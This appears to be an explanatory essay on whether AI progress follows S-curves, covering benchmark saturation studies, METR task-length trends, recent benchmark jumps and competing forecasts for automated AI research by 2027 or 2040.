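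The wider inference, that AI progress was stalling, was soon proved wrong. The month after the news reports, OpenAI announced o3, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning and scored high on GPQA. The same thing had happened in Go, where new training methods added far more strength than extra hardware. In both cases the slowdown was real for one way of using computing power, but people were wrong to treat it as a limit on the whole field.

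Redwood Research's forecast may have been too cautious. Redwood extended a trend in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 170 days, and calculated that AI would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. It suggested that automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially around then. By November 2026, outside evaluators were already estimating a large speed-up at one company.

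### Two readings of the S-curve

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Its usual formula is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here *y* is performance at time *t*, *L* is the limit, *k* sets the speed, and *m* is the date when performance is halfway to the limit. Long before that date, the formula is almost the same as *y* = *L* × e^(−km) × e^(kt), which is exponential growth. *L* and *m* then affect the curve only through the product *L* × e^(−km). A high limit reached late and a low limit reached soon can therefore produce almost the same early data, and fitting a curve to that data cannot tell them apart.

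Percentage scores on a test often follow an S-curve even if the systems improve at a constant rate. Suppose the odds of a right answer double every year, starting at 1 to 16. Accuracy then goes from 6% to 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The yearly gain rises from 5 points to 17, then falls back to 5.

On one reading, progress on each task follows an S-curve because researchers use up the easy gains and the available data, so progress in AI as a whole must eventually flatten too. Gary Marcus's claim that deep learning is hitting a wall is close to this view. On the other reading, researchers move to a new task or method when progress on an old one flattens, and overall progress is a succession of S-curves.

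Even if every task levels off, the first conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one new task begins each year and each eventually adds 100 points to a total. Once the first few tasks have leveled off, the total rises by about 100 points a year as long as new tasks keep coming. The total levels off only if new tasks stop coming, or if later tasks add fewer points or take longer to add them.

Progress on vision and language tests seems to have come in one area after another. In Ott and colleagues' data, rapid work began on image classification in 2013, 3D vision in 2016, and image generation in 2017, and large gains in language came in 2018 and 2019. They also cite the 2021 *AI Index*, a yearly survey of the field, which reported that gains on vision tests were flattening while language models were becoming too capable for their tests.

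To see how common each kind of curve is, the team took every record with at least five successive best results over at least a year. A program then sorted the 1,079 resulting curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the curves were flat or nearly flat before a sudden rise, so a plateau is weak evidence that a task has reached its limit. The data end in 2022, and some of the 378 curves that had levelled off may have risen since. Others are flat only because researchers lost interest in the test. The sorting also measures each curve against its own first and last results, so a "sudden rise" may be small in absolute terms. Ott and colleagues used ImageNet as their example of steady growth, although its best score was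 levelling off near 91% at the time.

### How quickly newer tests wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language tests and rated 29 as highly saturated. They measured saturation by how close the top five models' scores were. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the estimated uncertainty of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large.

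The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the team calculated uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 91% on such a test and the fifth scores 89%, the index is 0.80, which the team classes as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, the same gap is nearly five times its margin of uncertainty, and the index is practically zero. When the team tried the actual number, the order of the 60 tests stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category.

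The index also can't distinguish a test that models have nearly maxed out from a task on which progress has stalled. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched together at 30% would look as saturated as five at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a new kind of model can make a test with bunched scores informative again.

The comparison between tests is more reliable than the count. About 43% of the tests from the previous two years were already saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Many new tests therefore saturated almost immediately, whereas ImageNet took about a decade. Keeping the answers private made no clear difference, though only four of the tests did so. Larger tests took longer to saturate. Tests written by experts also seemed to, but the evidence for that is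 weaker.

The same models can score close together on one kind of test and further apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), a small analysis by one author at a company, found that the scores of the five best models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, were within 1.3 points of each other, while the same models' scores on GPQA were spread over 9.1 points. Akhtar and colleagues add that many of the software tasks that models often fail have checks that reject working solutions. These errors, like those in ImageNet, make the field look closer to a limit than it is.

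### What the recent jumps prove

Progress on a benchmark can now be much faster than it was on ImageNet. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The odds of a right answer rose about 770-fold in 14 months. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy went from 59.3% to 91.0% in ten years, a sevenfold rise in the odds, although wrong labels held back the later scores.

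This jump, like the one on ARC-AGI-3, shows that deep learning as a whole had not levelled off by 2017, 2022 or 2024. Progress could still be following a single, much larger S-curve. As the formula shows, results from before the midpoint of such a curve contain almost no information about its height.

A series of tests that models have learned to pass is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. People design new tests around tasks that current models fail, but seldom around tasks that seem hopeless. As long as people keep choosing promising tasks, new tests will keep showing improvement, even if those tasks matter less and less.

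Measures that put many tasks on one scale avoid part of this problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times how long skilled people take to do a range of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. According to Margondai and colleagues, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It kept rising when ImageNet accuracy levelled off. But most employers would require a success rate far above 50%, and the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long.

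Margondai and colleagues also list abilities in which people still outperform AI. Some of their examples are out of date, such as scores under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of unfamiliar puzzles. Others are more recent, including a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Progress in mathematics and programming can continue through a succession of curves without extending to physical work.

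### The split over 2027 and 2040

Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade about what comes next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

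Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study estimating how fast better algorithms reduced the computing needed on ImageNet, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a later milestone than replacing AI researchers, so comparing the two dates overstates the disagreement. Their forecasts of a rapid, self-reinforcing rise to AI better than any human expert are closer to comparable. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of this happening before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives a higher chance of a similar outcome a year sooner.

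The group's own dates have moved a good deal. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes but acknowledged that extending METR's trend had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any length would. The three forecasters preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up engineers and how quickly that gain was doubling. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

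A METR study of Anthropic changed their minds in November. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. A combined score from many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had been rising by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, making the pace roughly 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. The *AI 2027* scenario had placed that speed-up about five months later.

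Each step in this estimate is uncertain. The figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. The 80% is an acknowledged guess. Most of the tests in the combined score have clear goals and answers that a program can check, and AI learns that kind of task fastest, so a faster rise on them may not mean that research as a whole is going twice as fast.

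The record in perception isn't enough to choose between these forecasts, because people did nearly all the research behind it. The nearest exception is NASNet-A, a 2018 image classifier designed by an automated search, but people set up that search. The network halved AlexNet's error but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. The record shows that progress within one method takes more and more computing, but not what happens when AI systems do the research themselves.

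Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each improvement needs than the last. As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. With a first doubling of 12 months, the entire series would fit within four years, though something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, would stop it first. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows despite AI's help. Neither the estimated cost of halving ImageNet error, which assumes fixed methods, nor the savings from better algorithms shows which case applies to AI research.

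The AI Futures Project's forecast will be the first to have a clear test, because its main milestone is due by the end of 2027. Erdil's median of 2040 will be harder to judge for years, because even rapid progress in the late 2020s would not strictly contradict it.
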